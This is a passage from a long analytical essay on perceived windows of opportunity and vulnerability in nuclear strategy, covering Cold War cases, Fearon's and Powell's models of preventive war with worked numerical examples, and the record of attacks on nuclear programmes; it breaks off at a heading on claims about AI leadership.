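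Sceptics point out that the alert was limited to certain air units and that the Soviet Union did not put its other strategic forces on a similar alert. Gordievsky knew nothing of the alert and suspected that the KGB operation might be an internal political ploy. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that the precautions resulted mainly from unstable leadership in Moscow, where Yuri Andropov needed the army's support to succeed Brezhnev. Others thought that Moscow had staged some of the precautions to push Washington towards a softer policy.

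Soviet commanders grounded aircraft for about a week, and American intelligence did not notice at first. This secrecy is evidence against the alert being staged to frighten Washington, since a government with that aim would have wanted its preparations to be seen. But the alert's limited scale suggests that officers were taking a precaution because they thought an attack was possible, not that the leadership expected one within days. The State Department's historians say that the available evidence does not settle what Soviet leaders believed.

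Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, offered the most convincing interpretation in January 1984. He thought that Soviet leaders were very nervous about "a decisive shift in the balance of military power" over the next five to ten years, but not especially nervous about an immediate war. In other words, they feared a window of vulnerability. The first Pershing IIs did not arrive in West Germany until after Able Archer, and the MX was not due until 1986.

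Each side could therefore see the other's attempt to protect itself as preparation for an attack. American strategists saw the large, accurate Soviet missiles as a first-strike force and wanted weapons that could destroy them. Those weapons gave Soviet commanders a stronger reason to fire their missiles before losing them if they thought war was coming. Intelligence officials who replied to Perroots in 1989 thought that fear of a surprise attack had led Moscow to consider a preemptive strike at the first sign of American nuclear preparations. Shelters and quieter submarines, like the dispersal of bombers in the 1950s, gave the other side much less reason to fear an attack or fire early.

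### Did the Soviet Union exploit its supposed advantage?

The Soviet Union did not attack the United States in the early 1980s, when the window was supposed to be open. That alone does not refute Nitze, whose main claim was that Soviet leaders would take more risks in regional conflicts. He saw the invasion of Afghanistan as proof.

The political scientist Robert Jervis challenged this reasoning in 1980. He argued that a lead in surviving missiles could bring political gains only if both sides expected a nuclear war to spare their cities.

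The timing does not fit Nitze's claim well either. The Soviet Union intervened in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, years before the window was due to open. Gray had a simpler explanation for Soviet confidence. To intervene abroad, Moscow needed only enough nuclear weapons to deter the United States from using its own, and it could have those without being able to destroy American silos.

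The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan fits the predicted dates better, but Nitze's biographer finds a defensive motive more convincing. Brezhnev feared that a pro-American government would take power on the Soviet border, and NATO's decision to deploy new missiles suggested that he had little left to lose in relations with the West. Nobody can show whether he would have held back if the United States had still had clear nuclear superiority.

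Events in Poland are stronger evidence against the idea that the Soviet Union was emboldened. In 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity threatened communist rule in Poland, which was far more important to Moscow than Angola or Ethiopia. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg, 2014) quotes the minutes of a meeting of Soviet leaders on 10 December, at which Andropov said that Soviet troops would not go in "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He was worried about Western economic sanctions.

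The historian Mark Kramer, who published many of these records in English, considered Andropov's remark an anomaly and doubted that Moscow would have accepted the loss of Poland. The Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so Soviet leaders never had to make that choice. But Trachtenberg notes that nobody at the meeting contradicted Andropov. Kramer also found that Soviet leaders repeatedly expressed worry about their country's declining relative power in transcripts of their meetings from as early as 1980.

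## 1984–2014: The theory of preventive war

Cold War arguments about windows concerned particular weapons and dates. From the 1980s, political scientists asked more generally why a declining state would fight a war when a deal could leave both sides better off. Their main answer was that a rising state can give up a great deal today but cannot make a believable promise about what it will demand once it is stronger.

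### Opportunity and fear

In *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow distinguished having an advantage from wanting to use it, two things the strategists of the 1970s had often treated as the same. But Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), objected that Lebow had mostly compared cases in which one state was stronger than another, rather than cases in which a state feared becoming weaker. The difference matters because a state that expects to stay ahead has an opportunity but no reason to act on it quickly.

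Levy preferred to study the preventive motivation, which can contribute to many wars, instead of treating preventive war as a separate type. One advantage is that researchers can then identify a preventive motive even when a state lets its enemy move first. Germany had such a motive in 1914, but Bethmann Hollweg insisted that it wait for Russia to mobilise, because he was worried about Britain's reaction and thought that the German Social Democrats would vote to fund only a defensive war.

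Levy argues that the motive for preventive war is stronger when leaders expect their state to decline quickly, expect it to end up far behind, think a later war is likely, and think they could win now with acceptable losses. He also cites psychological experiments in which people would pay more to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. If leaders behave the same way, they will take greater risks to keep a position than to gain one.

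A better chance of victory does not always strengthen the motive for preventive war. Levy notes that a state with an enormous lead over a weak but growing rival faces no immediate threat. The United States had such a lead over China in 1964 and would still be far ahead after the first Chinese nuclear test, so it lost little by waiting.

Political scientists also disagreed about which state was more likely to start a war. A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin had expected the rising challenger to attack in order to win the status that the existing order denied it. Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), replied that a rising state has little reason to fight early, since it could win more easily and with fewer losses by waiting. He thought the most dangerous state was one that had the strongest armed forces but faced a deep, apparently unavoidable decline. Such a state might still lead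 in soldiers and weapons while falling behind in economic strength, or in the population and resources it would need for future armies.

Copeland also argues that a declining state among several great powers needs a large military lead before it will attack, because the others may join forces against it. If there are only two great powers, the declining one may attack when it is merely equal or even somewhat weaker. Either superpower could therefore have become dangerous during the Cold War if it had foreseen a steep decline.

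### Why not make a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that explanations of this kind leave out why the two sides don't reach a settlement. Even if a declining state would do better to fight now than later, war is costly for both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

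The same reasoning applies to a rising state and a declining one. The rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it has every reason to buy its rival off. Fearon found two main reasons why such bargains might fail. The first is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. The second is the commitment problem: one side would have an incentive to break the bargain later, and no authority stands above states to stop it. (An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, has since applied both explanations to AI.)

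Fearon traced preventive war to a commitment problem. A declining state can have a reason to attack even when both states agree on who is stronger, how fast the balance is changing and what each of them wants, and even when both know that neither wants a war.

In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whereas in the usual account it fears that its rival will attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to demand better terms from the United States, which relied on imports, even though it would not have invaded. A government can therefore have a preventive motive without believing that war is inevitable, although Levy is surely right that such a belief makes the motive stronger.

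### The commitment problem in numbers

Arden and Borland are again two hostile states, and Borland is the rising one. In each period they divide something worth 1, such as the revenue from a disputed province. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. Arden would win a war with chance *p* now, but only with chance *q* from the next period onwards. War costs Arden *c*. Each period is worth *d* times as much to Arden as the one before, where *d* is less than 1 because people value the future less than the present.

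The whole province, held for ever, is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−*d*). Arden wins it with chance *p*, so war now gives Arden:

*p*/(1−*d*) − *c*

Peace gives Arden at most 1 today, if Borland hands over the entire revenue. From the next period Borland is stronger and sets the terms. It will offer Arden just enough to stop it from fighting, which is what a war would then be worth, *q*/(1−*d*) − *c*. If that figure is below zero, Arden would not fight even for nothing, so nothing is what it gets. Peace is therefore worth at most:

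1 + *d* × (the larger of 0 and *q*/(1−*d*) − *c*)

Arden attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. This is a simplified version of Fearon's model.

Let *d* be 0.9, so the whole province is worth 10. Let *p* be 0.7 and *c* be 2. War now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to Arden. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.4, a later war will be worth only 4 − 2 = 2. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so Arden attacks.

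Yet both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split of the revenue to war. Arden's 60 per cent would be worth 6 and Borland's share 4, whereas war would give Arden 5 and Borland 1, assuming that it also costs Borland 2. But Borland would not keep to the split. In the next period it could cut Arden's share to 20 per cent, and Arden would accept, because 20 per cent for ever is worth 2, which is all that war would get it by then. Borland can concede all of this period's revenue, but most of what Arden stands to lose lies in later periods, when a stronger Borland will decide how much to pay.

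The table shows how the choice changes with Arden's later chance of winning and the cost of war. Arden's chance of winning now is 0.7 in every row.

| Chance of winning later (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now | Highest value of peace | Arden's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 2 | 5 | 5.14 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

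With a cost of 2, war occurs if Arden's later chance of winning is below about 0.64. A sudden fall of six percentage points is therefore enough to cause war. Because Arden is patient, a slightly worse position forever matters more to it than one period of generous payments.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose Arden's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in six steps of 0.05 instead of all at once. Before the first step, war is worth 5 to Arden and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so Arden narrowly prefers peace, and it does so by slightly more before each later step. Arden ends up just as weak, but Borland can make up for each small loss with what it hands over in that period.

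### Imagined windows

Arden's leaders decide based on what they believe *q* to be. Suppose the true figure is 0.66 but their intelligence agencies tell them 0.4. They compare 5 with 2.8 and attack, but they should have compared 5 with 5.14, which means the window they saw did not exist.

In this example, Arden loses at most 0.14 from the mistake. Borland loses far more, since it gets 1 from the war and would have had at least 4.86 from peace. Borland therefore has a much stronger interest in correcting the forecast. But Arden has little reason to believe Borland's claim to be growing slowly, because Borland would say the same if it were about to overtake Arden.

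Van Evera thought windows were imagined far more often than they were real, and he made such errors central to his theory. He also thought beliefs were easier to change than power, so better information could prevent some wars even where nobody could stop a rival's growth.

Two rivals can each believe they are declining relative to the other. Levy suggests the war of 1870 as a possible case, in which France feared a rising Prussia and Prussia worried about French army reforms. If both forecasts concerned the same balance of military strength, at least one must have been wrong.

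### What nuclear weapons change

If war costs 7, it is worth nothing to Arden, because the cost equals what Arden could expect to win. Peace can be worth as much as 1 if Borland hands over all of today's revenue. Arden therefore stays at peace, even though it knows its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

Smaller increases in cost do much less. When *c* rises from 2 to 4, the value of war falls from 5 to 3, but the value of peace falls almost as far, from 2.8 to 1, because a costlier war also weakens Arden's bargaining position later. Above 4, Arden already expects nothing in later periods, so a higher cost reduces only the value of war. Peace becomes the better choice once the cost passes 6. The cost of war may therefore do little to restrain a declining state unless the war would be catastrophic, in which case it restrains the state even when the decline is steep.

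This assumes that war would be as catastrophic now as later. In the late 1940s, war would have been less catastrophic for the United States than it would be later, because the Soviet Union had no means of atomic retaliation. Suppose war reduces Arden's payoff by 2 before Borland can retaliate and by 7 afterwards. Even if Arden's chance of victory stays at 0.7, it has a reason to attack, since war now is worth 5 and peace at most 1. Nuclear weapons can remove the temptation to fight once both sides can retaliate, but the years just before then may be the most dangerous.

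NSC 68 had warned of such a danger, predicting that the United States would lose its immunity by 1954. The United States nevertheless did not start a preventive war, but this does not necessarily contradict the theory. In Fearon's model, the cost of war is measured relative to the value of what a state could win, so it can be high even when a state expects few casualties, if the state sees little to gain from victory. Moral aversion and the likely loss of allies can also count as costs. But historians can then explain almost any restraint by saying that the cost must have been high. To test the model, they need evidence of how leaders judged the cost at the time.

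### Who sets the terms later?

The calculation so far makes the harsh assumption that Borland has all the bargaining power once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asked the more demanding question of when there is no promise at all that the rising state could keep.

Borland's promise can be credible only if keeping it leaves Borland at least as well off as a war would. If Arden's chance of winning falls to 0.4, Borland's rises to 0.6, and a later war is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to Borland. Borland could therefore credibly promise to leave Arden up to 6 of the remaining 10. If Arden also got everything today, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to Arden, more than the 5 it expects from war. By this calculation, war is unavoidable only if Arden's later chance of winning falls below about 0.24.

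Between 0.24 and 0.64, the outcome depends on which state will have the stronger position in later bargaining. Arden may accept its decline if it expects to keep some other means of pressure, such as allies or control of trade. Under Powell's general rule, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the "bargaining surplus", the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 4, the two states' combined cost of war.

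Powell showed that the same rule covers two other dangers. One is a large advantage in striking first, which means either side could suddenly gain power by attacking. The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding it to keep the peace strengthens the rival, which may then demand more.

He also described a cause of war that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight one war rather than pay for deterrence indefinitely. Eisenhower had raised this possibility in his 1953 letter to Dulles.

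These models usually treat a state as a single decision-maker. Levy thought domestic politics could strengthen the preventive motive, for example when a government feared it was losing power at home as well as abroad. Powell added that factions within a country can face a commitment problem of their own. If they cannot agree on how to share power in the future, their country may go to war even though a united government would not.

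### Why windows obstruct agreements

When there is a window, the declining state wants an agreement that freezes the balance now, while the rising state wants to freeze it later. If Arden and Borland fixed Arden's chance of winning at 0.7, the threat of war would still be worth 5 to Arden, and Borland could never offer Arden less. If they waited one period and fixed the chance at 0.4, the threat would be worth only 2.

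Borland gets 5 from a freeze today. If it waits and isn't attacked, it gets at least 7.2, and if Arden attacks, it gets 1. So Borland will accept a freeze only if it believes Arden would otherwise fight. Once war is too damaging for Arden to threaten, Borland can refuse and wait. A window can therefore block an agreement even when there is no risk of it causing a war.

The declining state also has to foresee its decline. American officials largely failed to do this with MIRVs in 1970. If both states expect to be ahead later, neither wants to sign an agreement yet. If both expect to fall behind, both want a freeze, although they have a motive to attack while they wait for one.

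The freeze must also last, because Arden gains nothing from a treaty that Borland can break as soon as it is stronger. Fearon noted, as a partial solution, that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. He found a precedent in the older European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make comparable gains. A transfer of land changes the balance of power itself, so it does not depend on the rising state keeping a promise. Economic growth or technical knowledge would be harder to transfer.

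Van Evera added that windows make diplomacy too hasty. A state that wants to settle a dispute before its power declines may cut talks short or fail to give a clear warning. His examples include the Soviet Union's negotiations with Finland in 1939, which ended in war. He thinks Finland underestimated how determined the Soviet Union was, partly because it had too little time to find out. A deadline can get two sides to negotiate, but it also leaves them less time to correct such errors.

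Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that all these problems are worse when conquest is easy. Suppose one state has twice as many troops as its neighbour and the ratio will soon be reversed. If an attacker needs three times as many troops to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If it needs only one and a half times as many, the first state can conquer its neighbour now, but its neighbour will be able to conquer it after the change.

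Easy conquest also makes arms control harder to verify. A small violation could bring a decisive advantage, so each government demands thorough inspection of the other. But each also has more to lose if the other learns its secrets, so it allows less inspection. This secrecy creates new windows, because a state that discovers a rival's build-up late has less time to respond. By this argument, states are least able to reach an agreement when the shift in power is most dangerous.

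### Arming in secret

In Fearon's basic model, power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. But states usually choose whether to build a weapon. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that this changes the result, because peace prevails if the other side can see that choice perfectly.

Suppose that Arden's chance of winning will stay at 0.7 unless Borland builds a new weapon, which would lower it to 0.4. If Arden can see the work begin, it will attack, and Borland will end up with 1. Borland knows this, so it does not build the weapon. If the weapon would make less difference, or if war would do more damage, Arden would tolerate the weapon and Borland could build it openly, so there is no war in either case. China's first bomb, which American officials saw coming and tolerated, resembles the second case.

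Secrecy removes this protection. Borland may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is finished, and Arden knows this. Peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to Arden if Borland is not arming, but at most 2.8 if it is. War is worth 5. Arden therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that Borland is arming is above about 19 per cent. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent and its estimate is accurate, four out of five such attacks will be against a state that is not building the weapon.

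Better means of attack can make this worse. If a quicker or cheaper way to strike raised the value of an attack to 5.4 for Arden, and the other figures stayed the same, a suspicion of 4 per cent would be enough. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. A powerful attacker deters most rivals from building the weapon, but it also needs less evidence before it strikes. Their example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States attacked on ambiguous evidence, and Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

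Their result concerns transparency about whether each side has decided to arm. Information about how weak a rival already is can have the opposite effect. When American intelligence corrected its estimate of the missile gap in 1961, for example, an American first strike looked more feasible. A weak state may therefore refuse inspections even if it has no secret programme, because inspectors would reveal targets to its enemy. Better knowledge of a rival's aims does not always make war less likely either. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

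## The record: how often windows were real and how often states acted

Fearon's and Powell's models explain why a declining state might attack, but not how often declining states do. Finding that out requires counting separately how many of the windows governments believed in were real and how often governments that believed in one attacked.

### Twelve Cold War windows

The table covers twelve windows that officials or their advisers described at the time. A window counts as real if later evidence shows an advantage or a shift in power of roughly the expected size, exaggerated if the shift was much smaller or less dangerous than expected, and imagined if the main advantage they described did not exist. It was usable if the stronger side could have expected an attack to succeed with consequences its leaders would accept. An asterisk marks an entry that the evidence does not settle.

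| Perceived window | Later evidence | Usable? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US opportunity: atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Real | Doubtful* | Proposed international control; did not attack |
| US opportunity: atomic superiority, 1950–54 | Real | Doubtful* | Rearmed; made firmer threats*; did not attack |
| US vulnerability: Soviet atomic attack from 1954 | Exaggerated | No | Rearmed |
| US vulnerability: bomber gap, 1955–57 | Imagined | No | Spent more on the Air Force |
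| US vulnerability: missile gap, 1957–61 | Imagined | No | Built missiles; protected its bombers |
| US opportunity: missile lead, 1961 | Real | Doubtful* | Studied a first strike; did not attack |
| Soviet vulnerability: the same lead, 1961–62 | Real | Doubtful* | Sent missiles to Cuba* |
| US opportunity: unfinished missile sites in Cuba, 1962 | Real | Doubtful* | Blockaded Cuba |
| US opportunity: China before its first bomb, 1961–64 | Real | No* | Planned an attack; did not carry it out |
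| Soviet opportunity: China's small nuclear force, 1969 | Real | Doubtful* | Threatened an attack* |
| US vulnerability: missile silos, early 1980s | Imagined* | No | Developed the MX; did not ratify SALT II* |
| Soviet vulnerability: new US missiles, early 1980s | Exaggerated* | No* | Watched for an attack; put some aircraft on alert |

Seven of the twelve windows were real, although the American lead of 1961 accounts for two of them, as an American opportunity and a Soviet vulnerability. All six windows of opportunity were real, but only one of the six windows of vulnerability was. A government that saw an opportunity was usually comparing forces that already existed, and it knew its own exactly, as American officials knew in 1946 that they had atomic bombs. Fear of vulnerability usually depended on a forecast of what a secretive rival would build. The one real vulnerability supports this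 explanation, because Soviet leaders in 1961 knew how few missiles they had.

Van Evera's remark that windows are often perceived but rarely real therefore fits the windows of vulnerability much better than the windows of opportunity. But he groups windows that were too small to exploit with those that did not exist, and none of the twelve windows was clearly usable. For example, the historian Holloway notes that Offtackle, the American emergency war plan of December 1949, assumed that bombing would not stop Soviet offensives.

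A lead might still be useful without an attack if it made threats more effective, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) contrasts Matthew Kroenig, who argues that the state with nuclear superiority is more likely to get its way in a nuclear crisis, with Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who conclude that nuclear weapons do not help states compel others. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think that both camps claim more than their evidence supports, mainly because most studies neglect strategic selection, the fact that states choose which crises to enter. A weak state that expects to lose may give way before a crisis begins, so the data may omit the cases in which superiority worked best.

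None of the twelve windows led to a preventive attack. In six of them, the state held the advantage and could have attacked before losing it. Six cases without an attack are limited evidence of restraint. Even if the true rate of attack were 39 per cent, six independent cases would all pass without one about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because the American government made five of the six decisions, so the cases were not independent.

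### Starting from wars

Studies that start from wars give a very different impression. Levy notes that historians have found preventive reasoning behind many decisions to fight. A. J. P. Taylor even wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Van Evera thinks that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses would not have started without a window, or belief in one. He lists thirteen windows that states used force to exploit, and judges that the attacker gained from only three: Japan's in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the United States' against Iraq in 1991. The failures include France in 1870, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

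Preemptive wars seem to be rarer, though the count depends on definitions. Van Evera cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who classed only three of 67 wars since 1815 as preemptive. Van Evera excludes one of the three, the 1950 clash between the United States and China in Korea, because he thinks China was seizing an opportunity rather than forestalling an attack. He adds Hitler's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940.

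None of these figures shows how likely a window is to cause a war, because they leave out the windows that closed peacefully. Lebow's work on brinkmanship crises comes closer, because some of those crises ended without fighting. According to Van Evera, Lebow found that fear of relative decline was a major motive for the states that started several of them. In later case studies, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that "need" explains the use of force better than "opportunity", meaning that leaders fight mainly because they feel they must, and less often because they see a chance to gain. The Cold War cases fit this view, since the largest American missile build-up followed an imagined vulnerability and the riskiest Soviet move, the deployment in Cuba, followed a real one.

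Van Evera tested his theory by asking whether policy in three countries changed as windows opened and closed. Nazi Germany was one of the clearest cases. Britain and France together outspent Germany on arms by about two to one in 1933, but by 1937 and 1938 Germany was outspending them by the same margin. Hitler talked of peace while Germany was behind and became openly aggressive once it was ahead. His ideology called for war against the Soviet Union, yet he attacked France first, partly because he expected France to strike while his army was busy in the east. Van Evera concludes that windows explain Hitler's wars in the west better than ideology does.

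The United States between 1950 and 1954 fits the theory less well. American policy did harden as the build-up took effect. In 1950 and 1951 the government planned a mild response if the Soviet Union attacked Berlin, but from 1952 it planned for general war. However, the United States never launched a preventive war, the theory's main prediction, and Van Evera counts this as a failed test. He suggests that the window was only medium-sized, and that American leaders expected their country to decline only to equality with the Soviet Union.

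Allan Stam, who reviewed Van Evera's book for a political science journal, thought it succeeded in developing hypotheses but was less successful in testing them on so few cases. Van Evera also chose Germany and Japan partly because their windows were very large, so the two cases are good evidence of how windows work but poor evidence of how often they matter.

### Comparing war with peace

Statistical studies can include the peaceful cases. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, pointed out that nobody had yet done a general study of this kind. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect.

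The two findings are compatible. Suppose one state is declining in 60% of pairs of states at war, and also in 60% of pairs at peace. A historian who studied only the wars would find a declining state in most of them, but knowing that a state was declining would not help predict whether it would fight.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached a different result with a different measure. They argued that a proper test must measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, which observed power does not show. In place of those expectations, they used a statistical model's forecasts of states' future power. As a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, so did the probability that another state would start a war against it.

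This is the better test of the theory, because a declining state has to act before the shift is complete. But the model forecasts what a careful observer with good data would expect, and leaders often expected something else. A model with accurate figures for Soviet missile production would not have predicted a missile gap in 1958. The result therefore supports the claim that foreseeable shifts make war more likely, but it does not test the effect of shifts that leaders only imagined. War can also remain unlikely even when the risk rises sharply. If two rivals have a one in 500 chance of war in an ordinary year, a shift that triples the risk raises it to 0.6 per cent.

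### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the best evidence on how often states act, because researchers have recorded attacks that governments considered and rejected as well as those they carried out. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects such cases from 1941 to 2000. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Another team later obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test the finding on new cases.

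In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that states' decisions to attack depended on whether they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

The likely consequences of an attack can deter a particular government even if they don't predict which nuclear programmes get attacked overall. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India spared Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly for fear of condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". The rivals that a government most wants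 to stop are often those best able to hit back, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from the effect of expected retaliation.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way. The Allies raided a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, for example, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime attacks, Israel's on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. They apparently treat American strikes on Iraqi plants in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict.

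Leaving Iran aside, Fuhrmann also names ten pairs of states in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear facilities but did not. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant, and Washington did not respond positively. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta, but the government called it off at the last minute.

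States attacked in two of the twelve pairs, or one in six. This rate is rough because the list mixes firm plans with vague hopes, such as Libya's wish to hit Israel's reactor at Dimona. Israel made both attacks, so the other states attacked in none of their ten pairs.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. Israel attacked those facilities in June 2025, as The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* recounts. The two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the attack fits the statistical finding about violent conflict. The United States bombed Iranian sites later the same month. Adding these two pairs of countries gives attacks in four of fourteen pairs, or a little over a quarter. *Nuclear costs of the Iran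 War* (2026), published by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International and written after a larger war had begun, lists the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and Iraq as states that have attacked nuclear facilities.

A count of bombing raids also leaves out less visible preventive action. Researchers at Georgia Tech collected cases in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and found that at least four countries had targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes.

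### Forecasts that were too high and too low

The imagined windows of vulnerability came from forecasts that were too high, but other American forecasts were too low. In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that most of the forecasts of Soviet missiles had been too low. Wohlstetter was arguing against the popular belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated the threat and so drove the arms race. His figures show that it did not always exaggerate, but they begin after the intelligence agencies had abandoned the claim of a missile gap, so they leave out the agencies' most famous overestimate.

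Two internal reviews in the CIA collection introduced by Garthoff support Wohlstetter on the 1960s. In February 1976 Robert Hewitt and two colleagues wrote that the estimates of the mid and late 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviet Union was to build a large force. But over the same years, analysts expected more Soviet missile defences than Moscow built.

Hewitt and his colleagues found that the agencies had overestimated some parts of the threat to American silos and underestimated others. Soviet missiles had become accurate more slowly than forecast, but they could carry more weight and more warheads than forecast. The agencies had therefore admitted their underestimates before Team B began work. Hewitt's team added that its judgement on accuracy held only if the current estimates were correct, but those estimates still overstated the missiles' accuracy.

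In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces since the early 1960s.

| Forecasts | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Number of ballistic missiles | Much too high |
| Mid-1960s | Number of ICBMs | Missed a massive build-up |
| 1970s | Missile launchers and bombers under SALT limits | Accurate |
| 1970–77 | Total nuclear weapons | Within the forecast range, partly by luck |
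| 1974–86 | Replacement of old weapons with new ones | Too fast in every annual estimate |

Analysts were lucky in the mid-1970s because two of their errors cancelled out. They expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they eventually did, but they expected new missiles with MIRVs to enter service much faster than they did. In 1975, for example, the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would replace more than 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced 56 per cent.

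The reviewers also checked the predicted dates for 17 new Soviet weapons. Ten entered service later than predicted, six on time and one earlier. If the forecasts had been equally likely to err in either direction, there would have been about a 1 in 170 chance that at least ten of the eleven wrong ones were too early. The forecasts probably did tend to overestimate Soviet speed, although the same analysts made many of them and may have repeated one mistake.

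Part of the bias was a reaction to an earlier underestimate. Analysts cut their projections after the missile gap proved false, just as Soviet engineers were solving the problems that had held their ICBMs back. The analysts missed the build-up that followed and then expected its pace to continue, but the Soviet Union never deployed missiles that fast again. The reviewers advised their colleagues to check each new forecast against ten years of earlier ones, because small annual corrections could hide a lasting error.

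Arms control made some Soviet capabilities easier to forecast. By 1971 analysts could assume that the Soviet Union would stay within the SALT ceiling on launchers, and their forecasts of launcher numbers were accurate for the rest of the decade. No agreement limited missile accuracy, and analysts made serious errors in forecasting it.

### What the gaps in the evidence do to the count

The table of twelve windows probably overstates the share that were imagined. False alarms such as the missile gap became famous because they were embarrassing, while shifts that officials overlooked caused less argument. The table omits the Soviet ICBM build-up after 1965 because American analysts did not see it coming, and the closing of the American lead in MIRVs because officials gave it little thought. Both shifts were real, and adding them would raise the share of real windows from seven in twelve (58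 per cent) to nine in fourteen (64 per cent).

A build-up can also close a window before anyone learns whether it was real, making a sound warning look mistaken later. This happened to some extent with the American bomber bases, which were vulnerable in 1957, before the Air Force dispersed its aircraft. If the bases were counted separately from the missile gap, two of seven windows of vulnerability would be real instead of one of six. The objection is much weaker in the other cases, because American defences do not explain why the Soviet Union had so few missiles in 1961 or why its missiles were so inaccurate later.

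The other count, of how often states attacked, leaves out many cases in which nothing happened, because a government that never considers an attack leaves no plans for historians to find. Fuhrmann notes that Israel did not raid Algeria's nuclear plants, and that an American attack on Britain's in the early 1950s was unthinkable. Including every such programme would push the rate of attack well below one in six. Counting secret plans that governments dropped and never disclosed would lower it too.

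But sometimes no attack happens because a state feared one and so did not arm, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. The rate of attack is therefore a poor measure of how much the threat of attack changes behaviour.

The largest uncertainty is whether nuclear cases resemble others. Ten of the thirteen windows on Van Evera's list date from before 1945. In the other three, Israel attacked Egypt twice and the United States attacked Iraq, and neither target had nuclear weapons. The peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes also hit states that had not yet built a bomb. Cold War restraint is therefore a poor guide to how a state would treat a rival that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The record on nuclear programmes is more relevant to that situation, and it suggests an attack rate between one in six and a little over one in four among governments that considered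 an attack, with Israel responsible for most of the attacks.

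## 2016–2026: Claims about who leads in AI

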